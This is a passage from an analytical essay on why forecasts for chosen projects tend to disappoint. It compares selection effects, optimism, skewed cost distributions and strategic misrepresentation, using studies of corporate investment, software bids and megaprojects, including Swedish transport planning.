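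| Average error of rejected projects | Negative | Positive, as for accepted ones | Their true values are rarely known |
| Average error of projects drawn by lottery | Zero | Positive | Earlier screening of the pool |
| Error as the share accepted falls | Usually rises | No change | More competition, so more shading of figures |
| Error as the true payoff rises | Falls | No change | Luck after the decision; shrunk forecasts |
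| Error in forecasts that played no part in the choice | Zero on average | Positive | Errors that go together; shading of only the figures that count |
| Error of fresh estimates after the choice | Zero on average | Positive | Reuse of old figures; changes of scope |
| Error of the same person's next estimate, if nothing depends on it | Zero on average | Positive, and equal for everyone unless dispositions differ | A faulty method that she uses each time |

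## What do companies' investment records show?

Companies normally forecast what a proposed machine or factory will cost and earn. Managers have complained for decades that results fall short of those forecasts. Brown (1974) argued in *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* that selection could explain the shortfall.

Brown returned to the subject in *The Rate of Return of Selected Investment Projects* (1978). According to Rasmusen's *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (1992), Smidt made the same point in 1979, and Miller argued from 1978 on that managers should therefore demand more from a project than its forecast seems to require.

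Chen and Manes (1983) describe another cause of overestimates, which involves neither selection nor optimism, in *A Note on Bias in Capital Budgeting Introduced by Stochastic Life*. Analysts often value a machine as if it will last exactly its expected life. Suppose a machine earns £1 million a year, future earnings are discounted at 10 per cent a year, and the machine is equally likely to last four years or six. Losing the fifth year's earnings costs £621,000 in today's money, while gaining the sixth year's adds only £564,000, so assuming a five-year life slightly overestimates the machine's value. Chen and Manes put the usual error at 1 or 2 per cent, though it reaches 15 per cent in one of their examples.

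### Forecasts and results

*Fifty years of Research on Accuracy of Capital Expenditure Project Estimates* (Linder, 2005) reviews 25 studies of companies' investment forecasts. The table gives five with clear figures. All five concern investments the companies went on to make, so selection may have affected every result.

| Companies and year of study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
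| One US manufacturer, 1959 | Forecast and actual savings | 5.6% below forecast overall; single investments from 269% below to 233% above |
| Three large US manufacturers, 1960 | Forecast and actual profitability of 150, 71 and about 60 projects | 99%, 77% and 96% of forecast |
| 38 Finnish manufacturers, 1966 | Companies' own reports | Three quarters typically beat their forecasts |
| One large US manufacturer, 1970 | Forecast and actual value of 50 projects | 110% of forecast for cost-cutting, 60% for expansion, 10% for new products |
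| 241 large US companies, 1976 | Companies' own reports | Optimistic errors nearly three times as common as pessimistic ones |

Selection among unbiased forecasts can't explain the projects that beat their forecasts on average, because projects chosen by such forecasts never do better than forecast on average. Either the Finnish forecasters were cautious enough to outweigh the effect of selection, or the economy did better than they expected. Rasmusen suspects that economic growth in the 1960s explains a similar case, an American company whose forecasts for 57 new products and processes were too pessimistic 25 times and too optimistic 26 times.

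The 1970 study fits selection better. Its author, Joseph Bower, thought that a company can forecast its own cost savings more easily than a product's price and sales. If so, selection should produce more disappointment with new products, and the study found more. In the yes-or-no example, accepted projects were worth half their estimates because noise and true values varied equally. For selection alone to explain why new products were worth only a tenth of their estimates, the noise would need a standard deviation three times that of the true values. Forecasts for new products might be that noisy. But forecasters also have the most room to be hopeful where they have the fewest facts, so the pattern doesn't rule out optimism.

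In Carter and Williams's 1958 report on 246 British companies, the correlation between forecast and actual earnings was 0.13. If the ministry in the yes-or-no example had noise three times as variable as the true values, the correlation among its accepted projects would be about 0.20, and it would have overestimated nine in ten of them. The companies' forecasts seem to have been at least that bad, yet they overestimated and underestimated their earnings about equally often. Perhaps they didn't choose by these forecasts, or made them cautiously. Much of the mismatch may also have been luck after the decision, which lowers the correlation without causing any selection effect.

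A 1981 study of 44 chemical and mineral plants, each the first of its kind, comes close to testing whether estimates stay too low when people make new ones after choosing a project. Estimates from early in the engineering work were 78 per cent of the final cost, those from later in that work were 83 per cent, and those from the start of construction were 93 per cent. The estimates kept rising, as they would if the engineers were optimistic. However, a company can cancel a plant until construction starts, so it may have made its choice after most of these estimates. The engineers may also have reused old figures in the later estimates.

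Pruitt and Gitman surveyed financial officers at the 500 largest US industrial companies in 1986 and got 121 replies. Of those who replied, 80 per cent thought that revenue forecasts for investment proposals were too high, and 43 per cent thought that forecasts of the initial outlay were too low. Asked why the revenue forecasts were too high, 37 per cent thought the error was intentional and 36 per cent blamed inexperience. But financial officers learn the results only for proposals that their companies accept, so even honest and experienced forecasters would have looked optimistic to them.

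Selection could also explain why more of the officers complained about revenue forecasts than about cost forecasts. When a company chooses projects by forecast profit, the average error splits between revenue and cost in proportion to the square of each forecast's noise. If revenue forecasts are twice as noisy as cost forecasts, four fifths of the error falls on revenue. This can't be checked against the officers' answers, though, because they gave opinions rather than measurements.

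Selection explains the World Bank's record less well. Rasmusen cites an internal report in which the average return that staff forecast for the Bank's projects rose from 17 per cent in 1968 to 29 per cent in 1980, while later estimates of the actual returns stayed between 13 and 17 per cent. Rasmusen counts this as consistent with selection. But the Bank's president at the time, Robert McNamara, wanted to lend more, and a lender that accepts a larger share of its candidates should normally see a smaller selection effect. The gap between forecast and actual returns instead grew by at least 8 percentage points, which looks more like the result of pressure to raise the forecasts.

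Linder concludes that many errors came from one-sided forecasting and not from bad luck. He doesn't consider selection, which makes the errors one-sided even when the forecasting isn't. He does note that most samples were small, and he suspects that companies refused to take part for fear of losing face. Answers may also depend on whom a researcher asks. When Philip Bromiley interviewed staff at heavy manufacturers, he found that some companies kept an optimistic forecast to motivate junior managers, an accurate one for senior managers and a cautious one for bankers. In *Do Forecasts Produced By Organizations Reflect Anchoring and Adjustment?* (1987), Bromiley found that biases differed between organisations and between the items they forecast. This is hard to reconcile with a single human tendency that affects every company's forecasts alike.

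### Why companies demand more than their cost of capital

A company's *cost of capital* is the return that its investors and lenders require. In principle the company gains from any investment that returns more than this, but many companies require a higher return, called a *hurdle rate*. In 1982 Hayes and Garvin, whom Rasmusen quotes, complained that companies with pre-tax returns below 20 per cent were demanding 30 per cent or more from new investments. Linder describes a similar finding from 1971, in which Ross Henderson calculated that the largest US industrial companies earned about 8 per cent on their capital, while most had hurdle rates of about 15 per cent. Henderson strongly suspected that investments were falling short of their planned returns on a massive scale.

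Rasmusen shows that a manager who understands selection would set a high bar too. He compares a new project, whose value she can only estimate, with carrying on as before, whose value she knows. If true values and noise follow bell curves, she should accept the project only if its estimate exceeds:

threshold = s + (τ² / σ²) × (s − m)

Here s is the value of carrying on, m is the average value of new projects of this kind, σ is the standard deviation of their true values and τ is that of the noise. Suppose s is 100, m is 90 and σ is 15. She should accept any project with an estimate above 101 if τ is 5, above 110 if τ is 15, and above 171 if τ is 40. The ministry applied the same rule to its worse class of projects when it accepted only those with estimates above 1.

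The manager needs the extra margin only if m is lower than s. If the average new project is as good as carrying on, the threshold is 100 however noisy the estimates are. The projects she accepts will still disappoint her on average, but a stricter rule would not earn her more. Rasmusen expects m to be lower than s for most companies, because they picked their present methods from several candidates, or survived because those methods were good. More successful companies should therefore be harder to persuade to change. If carrying on is worth 110 and τ is 15, the threshold rises to 130, 20 above the present value instead of 10.

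A company that does everything right can still show the pattern that worried Henderson if it follows the same rule. Suppose the cost of capital is 10 per cent and candidate projects return 5 per cent on average, with true returns and noise each having a standard deviation of 5 points. The formula gives a hurdle rate of 15 per cent.

| Hurdle rate | Average forecast return of accepted projects | Average actual return | Shortfall |
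|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the cost of capital) | 14.2% | 9.6% | 4.6 points |
| 15% | 18.2% | 11.6% | 6.6 points |

With the higher hurdle, the company earns more than its cost of capital, but its actual return is below the hurdle, and its results fall further short of its forecasts than they would with the lower hurdle. An outsider could easily think the higher hurdle is the worse policy, though it is the better one. A hurdle rate improves the choice of projects but does not change the forecasts.

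Companies may set high hurdles for reasons other than correcting for selection. A company with a 10 per cent cost of capital should also use a hurdle of 15 per cent if its forecasts contained no noise but were all 5 points too high. Managers might also dislike risk, although Rasmusen thinks this is too weak an explanation. He takes the extra return that American shares paid between 1889 and 1978 as the price of risk. At that price, a manager for whom both s and m were 100, with σ and τ both 15, would accept anything above 103. To demand about 110, she would have to dislike risk roughly four times as much. Companies may also ration their managers' time, which has the same effect as a high hurdle.

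The explanations differ over which projects should face the highest hurdle. A correction for selection should be larger where estimates are noisier, and smaller where the true values of candidates vary more. A manager who dislikes risk would raise her threshold in both cases. A correction for shared optimism would be the same for every project. Rasmusen cites Ross's 1986 study of twelve manufacturers, in which Ross found that hurdle rates for energy-saving investments were close to the cost of capital for large projects and higher for small ones. This fits a correction for selection if companies estimate small projects more roughly. It would also fit if the people who estimate large projects also decide on them, and have already made the correction in their heads. Rasmusen's argument could also explain why companies seem short-sighted, since a company that can't forecast distant returns accurately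 should demand more from long-term projects.

Managers can reach the right hurdle without understanding any of this. Rasmusen suggests that they may raise it until the projects they accept turn out better than what those projects replaced. They may believe they are allowing for staff who have grown fond of their own proposals. In Pruitt and Gitman's survey, 59 per cent of the officers agreed that decision-makers regard forecasts as optimistic and adjust them, and 20 per cent disagreed. This trial and error corrects for selection, optimism and padding together, so we can't infer from the resulting hurdle how much of each there was.

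### What executives believe about things they don't choose

Forecasts of accepted projects can't show how executives judge before selection. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2010), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, avoided this problem by asking financial executives, mostly the chief financial officers of US companies, about the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. In 40 quarterly surveys between 2001 and 2011, each executive gave an expected return for the coming year. They also gave a low figure, which they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure, which they thought it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two 80 per cent of the time, but it did so in just over 36 per cent of more than 13,300 forecasts.

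These forecasts cover only 40 overlapping one-year periods in one market, including the crash of 2008, so the sample is smaller than it looks. Ben-David and colleagues allowed for the overlap and still found a gap far too large to be due to chance. Even in calm periods, no more than about 60 per cent of returns fell inside the ranges. The average range was about 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80 per cent of yearly returns since 1950 spanned 42.2 points.

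Selection among projects can't have caused this overprecision, because no one picked the forecasts for being favourable. But overprecision is different from expecting too high a return. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to be the cause either. The researchers asked executives how many years it takes to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubles every year, and those who gave worse answers were no more overprecise. Usually only 5 to 8 per cent of the executives invited replied, though the researchers found no sign that optimistic or overprecise executives were more likely to reply.

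The surveys also measure dispositional optimism. Everyone was forecasting the same number, so any difference between two executives' forecasts came from their errors. Those who expected a higher one-year return than their colleagues in one survey tended to do so again, with a correlation of 0.40. The invented figures in the three-part model of error gave almost the same correlation, so they were realistic for at least this kind of forecast. They may not fit forecasts for factories and railways, where people have more to learn from the details of each case.

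In 2007 Ben-David and colleagues asked the same kind of question about returns on the executives' own investment projects. The answers implied an average standard deviation of 5.3 per cent, compared with a recent standard deviation of 36.5 per cent for listed companies' return on capital. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects.

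Companies whose financial officers were more overprecise about ten-year returns invested more. A difference of one standard deviation in overprecision was associated with extra investment of 0.6 per cent of the company's assets a year, compared with average investment of 8.7 per cent. Investment tended to rise after such an officer joined. Ben-David and colleagues don't claim that overprecision caused the increase, since a company that plans to expand may look for a confident person to finance it. They cite Goel and Thakor's theory that overconfident managers who take large risks either reach the top or get fired, while others end up in the middle. If that is right, executives are more overconfident than other people partly because companies promoted the ones whose risks paid off.

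In work published from 2005 onwards, Malmendier and Tate inferred chief executives' optimism from their personal investments. A chief executive who keeps more of her own money in her company than she needs to is presumably optimistic about it, though she may also have good information or want to reassure other shareholders. This measure doesn't depend on forecasts for accepted projects, so selection among projects doesn't distort it. Lin, Hu and Chen (2005), in *Managerial optimism and corporate investment*, instead measured optimism from managers' earnings forecasts at listed companies in Taiwan. They found that, in companies that had more difficulty raising money, investment followed cash flow more closely under optimistic managers than under others.

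Earnings forecasts have their own selection problem. According to the University of Iowa's *But a new UI study suggests some think they can* (2016), overconfident chief executives are more likely to publish forecasts voluntarily, and their forecasts tend to be too optimistic. Published forecasts therefore overstate how optimistic chief executives are in general.

### Software bids

Software clients often compare several bids for the same job, which makes selection easier to study. In InfoQ's *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, Magne Jørgensen puts the average overrun in working hours at about 30 per cent. He says underestimation is concentrated where suppliers compete on price. When companies write software for themselves, he finds no such tendency, and perhaps a tendency to overestimate. In-house developers are presumably just as optimistic as suppliers,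 so the contrast suggests that choosing the lowest bid causes much of the underestimation. But suppliers who compete on price also have a reason to bid low on purpose.

Jørgensen (2013), in *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development Projects*, tested the selection effect in an experiment with software professionals. According to his slides, *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)*, twenty developers estimated the same five tasks and then completed all of them, so he also had results for the estimates that a client would have rejected. Lower estimates had a greater risk of overrun. Jørgensen concluded that selection can explain much of the overrun in software projects. Evidence from real projects was consistent with this but had other possible explanations. He also gave software suppliers a bidding scenario and found that few were aware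 of the effect.

A low bid can also reflect a lack of skill, however. Jørgensen, Bergersen and Liestøl (2019) had 104 professional developers estimate several programming tasks and then take a test of programming skill. The least skilled gave the lowest and most overoptimistic estimates for the larger tasks. A client who picks the lowest bid will therefore tend to get a less skilled developer, who is likely to underestimate the next large job too. This tendency to underestimate is the dispositional part of the error, and in this case it is associated with worse work. Jørgensen's slides also report on almost 800,000 small projects arranged through the website vworker.com. Among developers with the same measured skill, a winning bid 25 per cent below the average bid was associated with a 9 per cent higher probability of failure.

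*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Aranda, 2011) reviews a field experiment in which Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad examined the psychological side. They paid 46 companies from various countries to estimate the same five projects, and randomly gave each company either the original description or an altered one. They altered the description in one of four ways: they shortened it, mentioned how little work the old system had taken, mentioned that the client expected a low price, or required the work to be done quickly. Similar changes had large effects on estimates in laboratory studies, but the effects in this experiment were much smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

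All 46 companies' estimates counted, whether or not a client would have accepted them, so selection did not affect the result. But the experiment measured how far misleading information shifted the estimates, not how far the estimates were from the work actually required. If every company was too optimistic from the start, comparing the groups would not reveal it. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that an anchoring effect measured in a laboratory will be the same size in a commercial bid. In his InfoQ article, Jørgensen still describes estimators as easy to mislead and says that nobody has found a reliable way to undo the effect of misleading information.

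Groups may be less overoptimistic than individuals. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) reports a controlled experiment in which experts who combined their estimates through unstructured discussion were less overoptimistic. This is evidence, at least for software, against the idea that a team planning a large project will be more optimistic than a person planning alone.

The results also depend on which projects are studied. In a well-known series of surveys, the Standish Group reported that estimates had improved greatly over the years. Jørgensen thinks the early surveys included too many troubled projects, and that the apparent improvement came from a more representative sample.

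The Danish study *Cost and schedule overrun in Government IT projects* uses Heckman's correction to try to deal with this problem. But the correction is only one possible reason for the small overruns the study found. Every project had gone to a national council for a risk assessment and had followed a compulsory project model, either of which could have made the estimates more realistic. The correction also adjusts only for which finished projects reached the researchers, so it can't show how optimistic the proposals were before the government chose among them.

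## What do megaproject overruns show?

Governments usually announce what a road or railway will cost, so public works have left a larger record of estimates and results than company investments have. Bent Flyvbjerg and his co-authors have compiled the best-known collections. They compare the estimate decision-makers had when they approved a project with the final construction cost, after removing inflation.

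*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries, worth about $90 billion in total. Final costs were 28 per cent above the estimates on average, and 86 per cent of the projects cost more than estimated. Railways overran by 45 per cent on average, bridges and tunnels by 34 per cent and roads by 20 per cent.

Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, used a larger collection of 2,062 projects in 104 countries, which also includes dams, power plants, buildings and bus rapid transit (buses with their own lanes). They also compared forecast and actual benefits, such as the number of passengers on a new line, usually for the first year of operation.

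| Type of project | Projects with cost data | Average cost overrun | Projects with benefit data | Average benefits compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 243 | 96% | 84 | −11% |
| Bus rapid transit | 6 | 41% | 4 | −58% |
| Railways | 264 | 40% | 74 | −34% |
| Tunnels | 48 | 36% | 23 | −19% |
| Power plants | 100 | 36% | 23 | −6% |
| Buildings | 24 | 36% | 20 | −1% |
| Bridges | 49 | 32% | 26 | −4% |
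| Roads | 869 | 24% | 532 | −4% |

For railways, roads, bridges and tunnels the two collections agree fairly well, but the larger one includes the original 258 projects, so it isn't an independent check. Flyvbjerg and Bester give the overrun for dams as 85 per cent in their text and 96 per cent in their table. Their 39 per cent average for all projects fits only the higher figure.

A few extreme projects weigh heavily in these averages. Flyvbjerg and Bester report a kurtosis of 724 for the cost overruns, compared with 3 for a bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much the extremes dominate. With 1,603 projects, a kurtosis that high means that one project accounts for at least 45 per cent of the total squared deviation from the average.

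Every project in both collections went ahead, so selection could have affected all of these figures. Flyvbjerg and Bester acknowledge that if governments carry out only the projects that look good on paper, the recorded estimates will lean towards low costs and high benefits, even if the estimates for all proposed projects were honest and balanced. They add that this is hard to correct for, because a rejected project has no final cost. They still conclude that the main problem with the estimates is bias, not error.

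### Flyvbjerg's case against honest error

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that forecasters who merely lacked data or good methods would overestimate costs about as often as they underestimated them, and by similar amounts. In the team's data, underestimates were far more common and also larger. The probability of getting such a lopsided result by chance was below one in a thousand.

That test rules out chance but not selection. Someone who picks the best-looking of three equally good options overrates her choice 87.5 per cent of the time, even if every estimate is unbiased. Fairly strict selection among unbiased estimates could therefore produce the 86 per cent in the transport records.

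Flyvbjerg and colleagues also argued that honest forecasters would have learned from experience, but they found no fall in overruns over 70 years. However, they knew the year of the decision for only 111 of the projects, and overruns varied widely, with a standard deviation of 39 points. The later half of those 111 would have had to overrun by about 15 points less than the earlier half for the difference to stand out from chance. With the year of completion, which they knew for 246 projects, the difference would still have had to be about 10 points. Flyvbjerg and Bester also found no improvement in the larger collection, which is better evidence on this point.

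If selection is the cause, though, the forecasters had little to learn, because a forecaster whose errors average zero over all proposals has no bias to remove. The people who needed to learn were those who chose projects and took the winning estimates at face value. A minister who approves a railway has often left office before it opens, which would make learning slow. But finance ministries outlast ministers, and it is odd that they didn't notice the pattern in 70 years. Selection doesn't explain why they kept believing the estimates.

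After ruling out honest error, Flyvbjerg and colleagues were left with two explanations, optimism and strategic misrepresentation. In 2002 they rejected optimism as a primary cause, arguing that it might explain a beginner's mistakes but that a whole profession was unlikely to keep deceiving itself for decades. They noted that promoters have strong incentives to publish low estimates and face few penalties for doing so. They concluded that lying best explained the underestimates, though they did not claim to have proved it.

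Their reason for rejecting optimism is weak. The students Buehler and colleagues studied remembered finishing late and still predicted they would be on time. Railway planners get much slower feedback, and the engineer who made the first estimate may never work on the finished line.

The direct evidence for misrepresentation is better because it comes from people who took part. Martin Wachs, a planning scholar who had supervised Flyvbjerg as a doctoral student, interviewed officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American transit projects. They repeatedly told him that they had revised forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. One had kept lowering the cost forecasts and raising the passenger forecasts for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the line disappointed, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*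 (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) quotes a planner from a later set of interviews who said that planners often know the real costs but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

A few cases have also gone to court. Executives who misled investors about the costs and completion date of two nuclear reactors in South Carolina pleaded guilty to fraud, according to Flyvbjerg and Bester. So deception does happen, but we don't know how much of the average overrun it causes, because nobody has interviewed planners from a representative sample of projects. Wachs acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial.

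An estimate alone seldom shows what its author believed. When Eurotunnel, the Channel Tunnel's owner, raised money from investors in 1987, its prospectus called 10 per cent a reasonable allowance for unforeseen costs. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call the prospectus deceptive because it presented a best case as the expected one. But someone who took the inside view could have given the same figure in good faith.

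Flyvbjerg has changed how he weighs delusion against deception. By 2018 he and his co-authors were calling them complementary explanations. In 2021 Flyvbjerg and Bester described advising the head of a large infrastructure company whose high-speed railway had gone over budget. He blamed delays, unexpected geology and inflation. They told him that the real cause was optimism about all three, unless he had misstated them on purpose. All three papers rely on much the same pattern of overruns, which cannot show whether the estimators were sincere. The change must therefore have come from elsewhere, mainly from giving more weight to psychological research.

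### Choosing among 461 Swedish proposals

Eliasson and Fosgerau ran a simulation to find out how large a selection effect real transport projects could produce, using the 461 road and rail proposals shortlisted for Sweden's 2010–2021 investment plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors that left the estimates right on average, and selected the 100 proposals with the highest estimated *benefit-cost ratio* (benefits divided by costs).

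The noise level in the simulation is the standard deviation of the errors as a share of the true figure. At a noise level of 0.3, the chosen projects cost about 15 per cent more than estimated, and the estimates of their benefits were about 15 per cent too high. At 0.5, both errors were about 30 per cent. Tougher competition increased both errors. When Eliasson and Fosgerau copied the list until it had 4,610 entries, set the noise to 0.4 and chose the best tenth, those projects cost almost 40 per cent more than estimated, and the estimates of their benefits were almost 30 per cent too high.

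Honest estimates could therefore produce an average overrun of 28 per cent. This is why Eliasson and Fosgerau say they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion.

The simulation contains no real outcomes, so it shows only what is possible. It assumes particular noise levels and independent errors across proposals. If planners price every proposal with the same mistaken figure for, say, the cost of a kilometre of track, selection has less effect. On the other hand, the simulation uses the listed values as true values, but these are estimates and probably vary more than the true values do. A wider spread of true values weakens the selection effect, so the simulation may understate it for this reason.

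The simulation matches railways better than roads. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's table, railways cost 40 per cent more than estimated and brought 34 per cent less benefit than forecast, which resembles the simulated result of choosing projects by noisy benefit-cost ratios under tough competition. Roads cost 24 per cent more than estimated, but their benefits were only 4 per cent below forecast. For selection on the ratio to explain the roads, cost estimates would have to be more than twice as noisy as traffic forecasts, because selection produces a larger error in the noisier estimate.

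Perhaps governments don't choose roads by their benefit-cost ratios. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that studies disagree about whether these ratios influence decisions at all, whereas cost almost always does because money is scarce. A ministry that chose roads mainly on cost would be disappointed mainly about cost. But promoters who know that ministers choose this way have the most reason to understate cost, so misrepresentation fits the road results equally well.

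The difference in accuracy between road and rail estimates is ambiguous in the same way. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested in 2002 that road estimates may be more accurate because American states receive most of their highway money by formula, while cities compete for rail grants. Competition gives cities a reason to make their projects look good, but it also directs grants disproportionately to cities whose estimates are too favorable by chance.

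### When Swedish costs rise

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, traced when Swedish cost estimates rose. He is affiliated with a university and with the Swedish Transport Administration, the agency that plans the projects. Sweden revises its twelve-year investment plan every four years. A project enters early planning, moves to late planning and then becomes ready to start, and the government must approve each step. Eliasson followed 292 projects through the plans that began in 2010, 2014, 2018 and 2022. He also compared estimates with final costs for 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022.

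| Period | Average increase in cost | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| From first entry in the plan to ready to start | Almost 60% | About 20% |
| From the last plan before the go-ahead to completion | 11% | 4% |
| From the go-ahead to completion | 4% | 1% |

These increases are on top of a construction cost index that rose faster than general inflation, so they were larger in real terms. In the first period, costs rose for about 70 per cent of projects, but only a quarter of all projects had increases of half or more. A minority with very large increases pulled the average increase up to almost 60 per cent.

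Selection explains the timing well. The government can formally drop a project at each step, but it usually drops only a few from each plan and often none. It effectively chooses projects when they first enter the plan, so the selection effect should appear in the first estimate. The estimate at the go-ahead hardly affects whether a project gets built, and an unbiased estimate that plays no part in the choice should be right on average. The average error at the go-ahead is 4 per cent, which is close to zero.

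The size of the early increase is harder to explain by selection alone. The 461 proposals in the simulation competed for the 2010 plan, the first in Eliasson's data. At a noise level of 0.5, choosing among them produced an overrun of about 30 per cent, half the actual figure. More noise would close the gap, but costs also rose in two stages. They rose by 28 per cent on average for projects that went from early to late planning, and by 48 per cent for those that went from late planning to ready to start. If selection were the only cause, the first fresh estimate should have removed the whole error, and later revisions should have gone down as often as up. These were partly different projects, and planners may have carried old figures over from one plan to the next. Even so, two large increases in a row suggest that something besides selection was raising the costs.

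The figures limit how much optimism there can have been, at least late in the process. Swedish planners who were optimistic by nature should still have been optimistic at the go-ahead. Their average error of 4 per cent is about three times its standard error of 1.3 points, so it probably isn't due to chance, but it is much smaller than the 24 per cent by which Buehler and colleagues' students underestimated the time a tutorial would take. The estimates may be accurate partly because of how managers use them, though. Eliasson says that project managers tend to treat an estimate as a budget to design to, and see little reason to look for savings as long as they stay below it. Projects that could have cost less will then cost about as much as estimated.

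Optimism could still be large early in a project, before anyone has surveyed the ground or settled the design, because uncertainty leaves more room for it. Eliasson also suggests that unusually optimistic people are more likely to become project managers, lobbyists and sources of new ideas. That would be dispositional optimism, but it would come from the selection of people instead of projects. He has no measurements of this, and he concludes that we don't know whether optimism is an important cause of overruns.

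Misrepresentation fits the timing as well as selection does. A promoter who wants a railway needs a low estimate until the project is in the plan, and can let the true cost emerge once cancellation is unlikely. Eliasson doubts that the Transport Administration would misrepresent costs, because its budget depends on total grants and not on the estimates for particular projects, but he accepts that outside promoters have the incentive. The government also sometimes orders the Administration to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail.

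### Growing projects and lopsided costs

Some of the early increase may not be estimate error, because Swedish projects often change between plans. Once a project is in the plan, local people can see the benefit of adding a better junction, but nobody knows which project elsewhere will lose the money. Landowners and municipalities whose cooperation the project needs can hold out for extras, because they know the government won't cancel it. Eliasson would like to know how much these additions cost, but planning documents usually list them without a price, if they list them at all.

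Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied in 2018 that growth of this kind is a symptom. They argued that the root cause of the overrun is that planners know from experience that projects grow but keep underestimating by how much. This is true of a planner who claims to forecast the final cost. If past railways grew by a fifth during planning and she allows nothing for it, she has committed the planning fallacy or misled her readers. But a planner may price the line exactly as drawn, and a minister may then mistake that price for a forecast of the final cost. In that case nobody was being optimistic about the line, and removing psychological bias wouldn't have made the estimate more accurate.

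Cost overruns can also be larger than savings, because a tunnel can cost three times its estimate but can't cost less than zero. Eliasson found that the most common change in estimated cost between first entry and readiness to start was close to zero, and he infers that early estimates reflect the most likely cost, not the average.

Suppose a project has a 70 per cent chance of costing £100 million and a 30 per cent chance of hitting bad ground and costing £240 million. Its most likely cost is £100 million, but its average cost is £142 million. If a planner always reports the most likely cost for such projects, most will finish on budget, but the average overrun will be 42 per cent. The overrun comes from reporting the most likely cost instead of the average, not from selection or optimism. She would make the same error on rejected projects, so a researcher who compared accepted and rejected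 ones would attribute it to optimism common to both.

We can use a lognormal curve, a common description of costs with a long upper tail, to test how much skewed costs explain. If planners report the most likely cost and the average overrun is 60 per cent, the curve implies that 71 per cent of projects will overrun, close to the 70 per cent in Sweden. It fits the median overrun less well, implying 37 per cent when the actual figure was 20. Flyvbjerg's transport records fit worse. With an average overrun of 28 per cent, the curve implies that only about 66 per cent of projects would overrun, but 86 per cent did. Skewed costs can explain a good part of the Swedish pattern, but the international one needs a further explanation.

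A planner who takes the inside view may give much the same figure but will think it is probably enough. Buehler and colleagues could look for this optimism by asking students how certain they were. Cost records don't include the planners' odds, so we can't tell from them which kind of planner made an estimate.

### Which estimate counts

The size of an overrun depends on which estimate it is measured from, and in Sweden the choice changes the average from almost 60 per cent to 4 per cent. Researchers have argued for decades about which estimate to use. In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui criticised Flyvbjerg's 2002 study on this point, among others. According to the reply by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui said that measuring from the decision to build may inflate the overruns, and recommended measuring from the budget at the time of contracting. Flyvbjerg and colleagues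 answered that the right starting point depends on the question. They said the contract budget is right for judging contractors, but only the estimate at the decision to build can show whether decision-makers were well informed.

Eliasson reports that James Odeck and Morten Welde, who study Norwegian roads, agree that the relevant estimate is the one used when the decision was made. He also cites their finding that most Norwegian cost increases came before construction began, as in Sweden. But the decision is hard to date. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the formal decision, by a parliament or a board, and admit that the real one often came much earlier. They say overruns measured from the real decision would typically be substantially higher, so their published figures are conservative.

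If a government had already committed itself to a project, and engineers then made new estimates before the formal vote, most of the selection effect should have disappeared by the vote. An overrun of 28 per cent after that would be hard to blame on selection. If the vote relied on old estimates, or if officials were still rejecting many projects at that point, selection remains a good possible explanation. To tell which case applies, one would need to know how many proposals each government rejected at the formal vote and how recent its estimates were.

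Measured overruns also depend on how researchers collect the data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe a 2016 study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which used two sets of projects. The institute's staff gathered data on 51 projects themselves, of which 65 per cent overran, and the average overrun was 52 per cent. In a consultancy's database of 542 projects, 34 per cent overran and the average overrun was 24 per cent. The staff measured mainly from the award of contracts, assumed no early overrun where they had no early estimate, and removed 56 projects with extreme overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept the award of contracts as a legitimate starting point, but say it makes the results impossible to compare with theirs. They object to the other two choices because these understate overruns.

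Flyvbjerg and colleagues include every project with reliable data in their collections, and argue that true overruns are probably larger because well-run projects are more likely to have such data. That is plausible, but auditors were among their sources and may pay more attention to projects in trouble, which could bias the data toward larger overruns. Large overruns aren't confined to their data, though. They point out that Love himself found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian transport projects, even when he measured from the contract.

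Italian projects show the opposite pattern to Swedish ones. Eliasson cites a 2019 study by Cavalieri, Cristaudo and Guccio, who found large overruns during construction, even though the authorities had tended to overestimate how much money a project would need. Eliasson suggests that Italian authorities may fear overruns and add too large a margin, which contractors can exploit. Initial estimates that are too high don't fit universal optimism. They also don't fit simple selection, which should make the estimates for chosen projects too low when they are chosen. The rules under which people estimate and build seem to matter as much as any general tendency.

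### Forecast and realised returns

A project that overruns its budget may still be worth building if its benefits also exceed the forecast. The Great Belt bridge in Denmark cost 45 per cent more than budgeted but brought 90 per cent more benefit than forecast, which made it profitable. Flyvbjerg and Bester found that in about 80 per cent of projects, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

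Some researchers see the combination of higher costs and lower benefits than forecast as a sign of systematic bias. But selection among noisy benefit-cost ratios also produces this combination, because underestimating costs and overestimating benefits both make a project more likely to be chosen. In Eliasson and Fosgerau's simulation, the two errors appear together in the chosen projects even though they were drawn independently.

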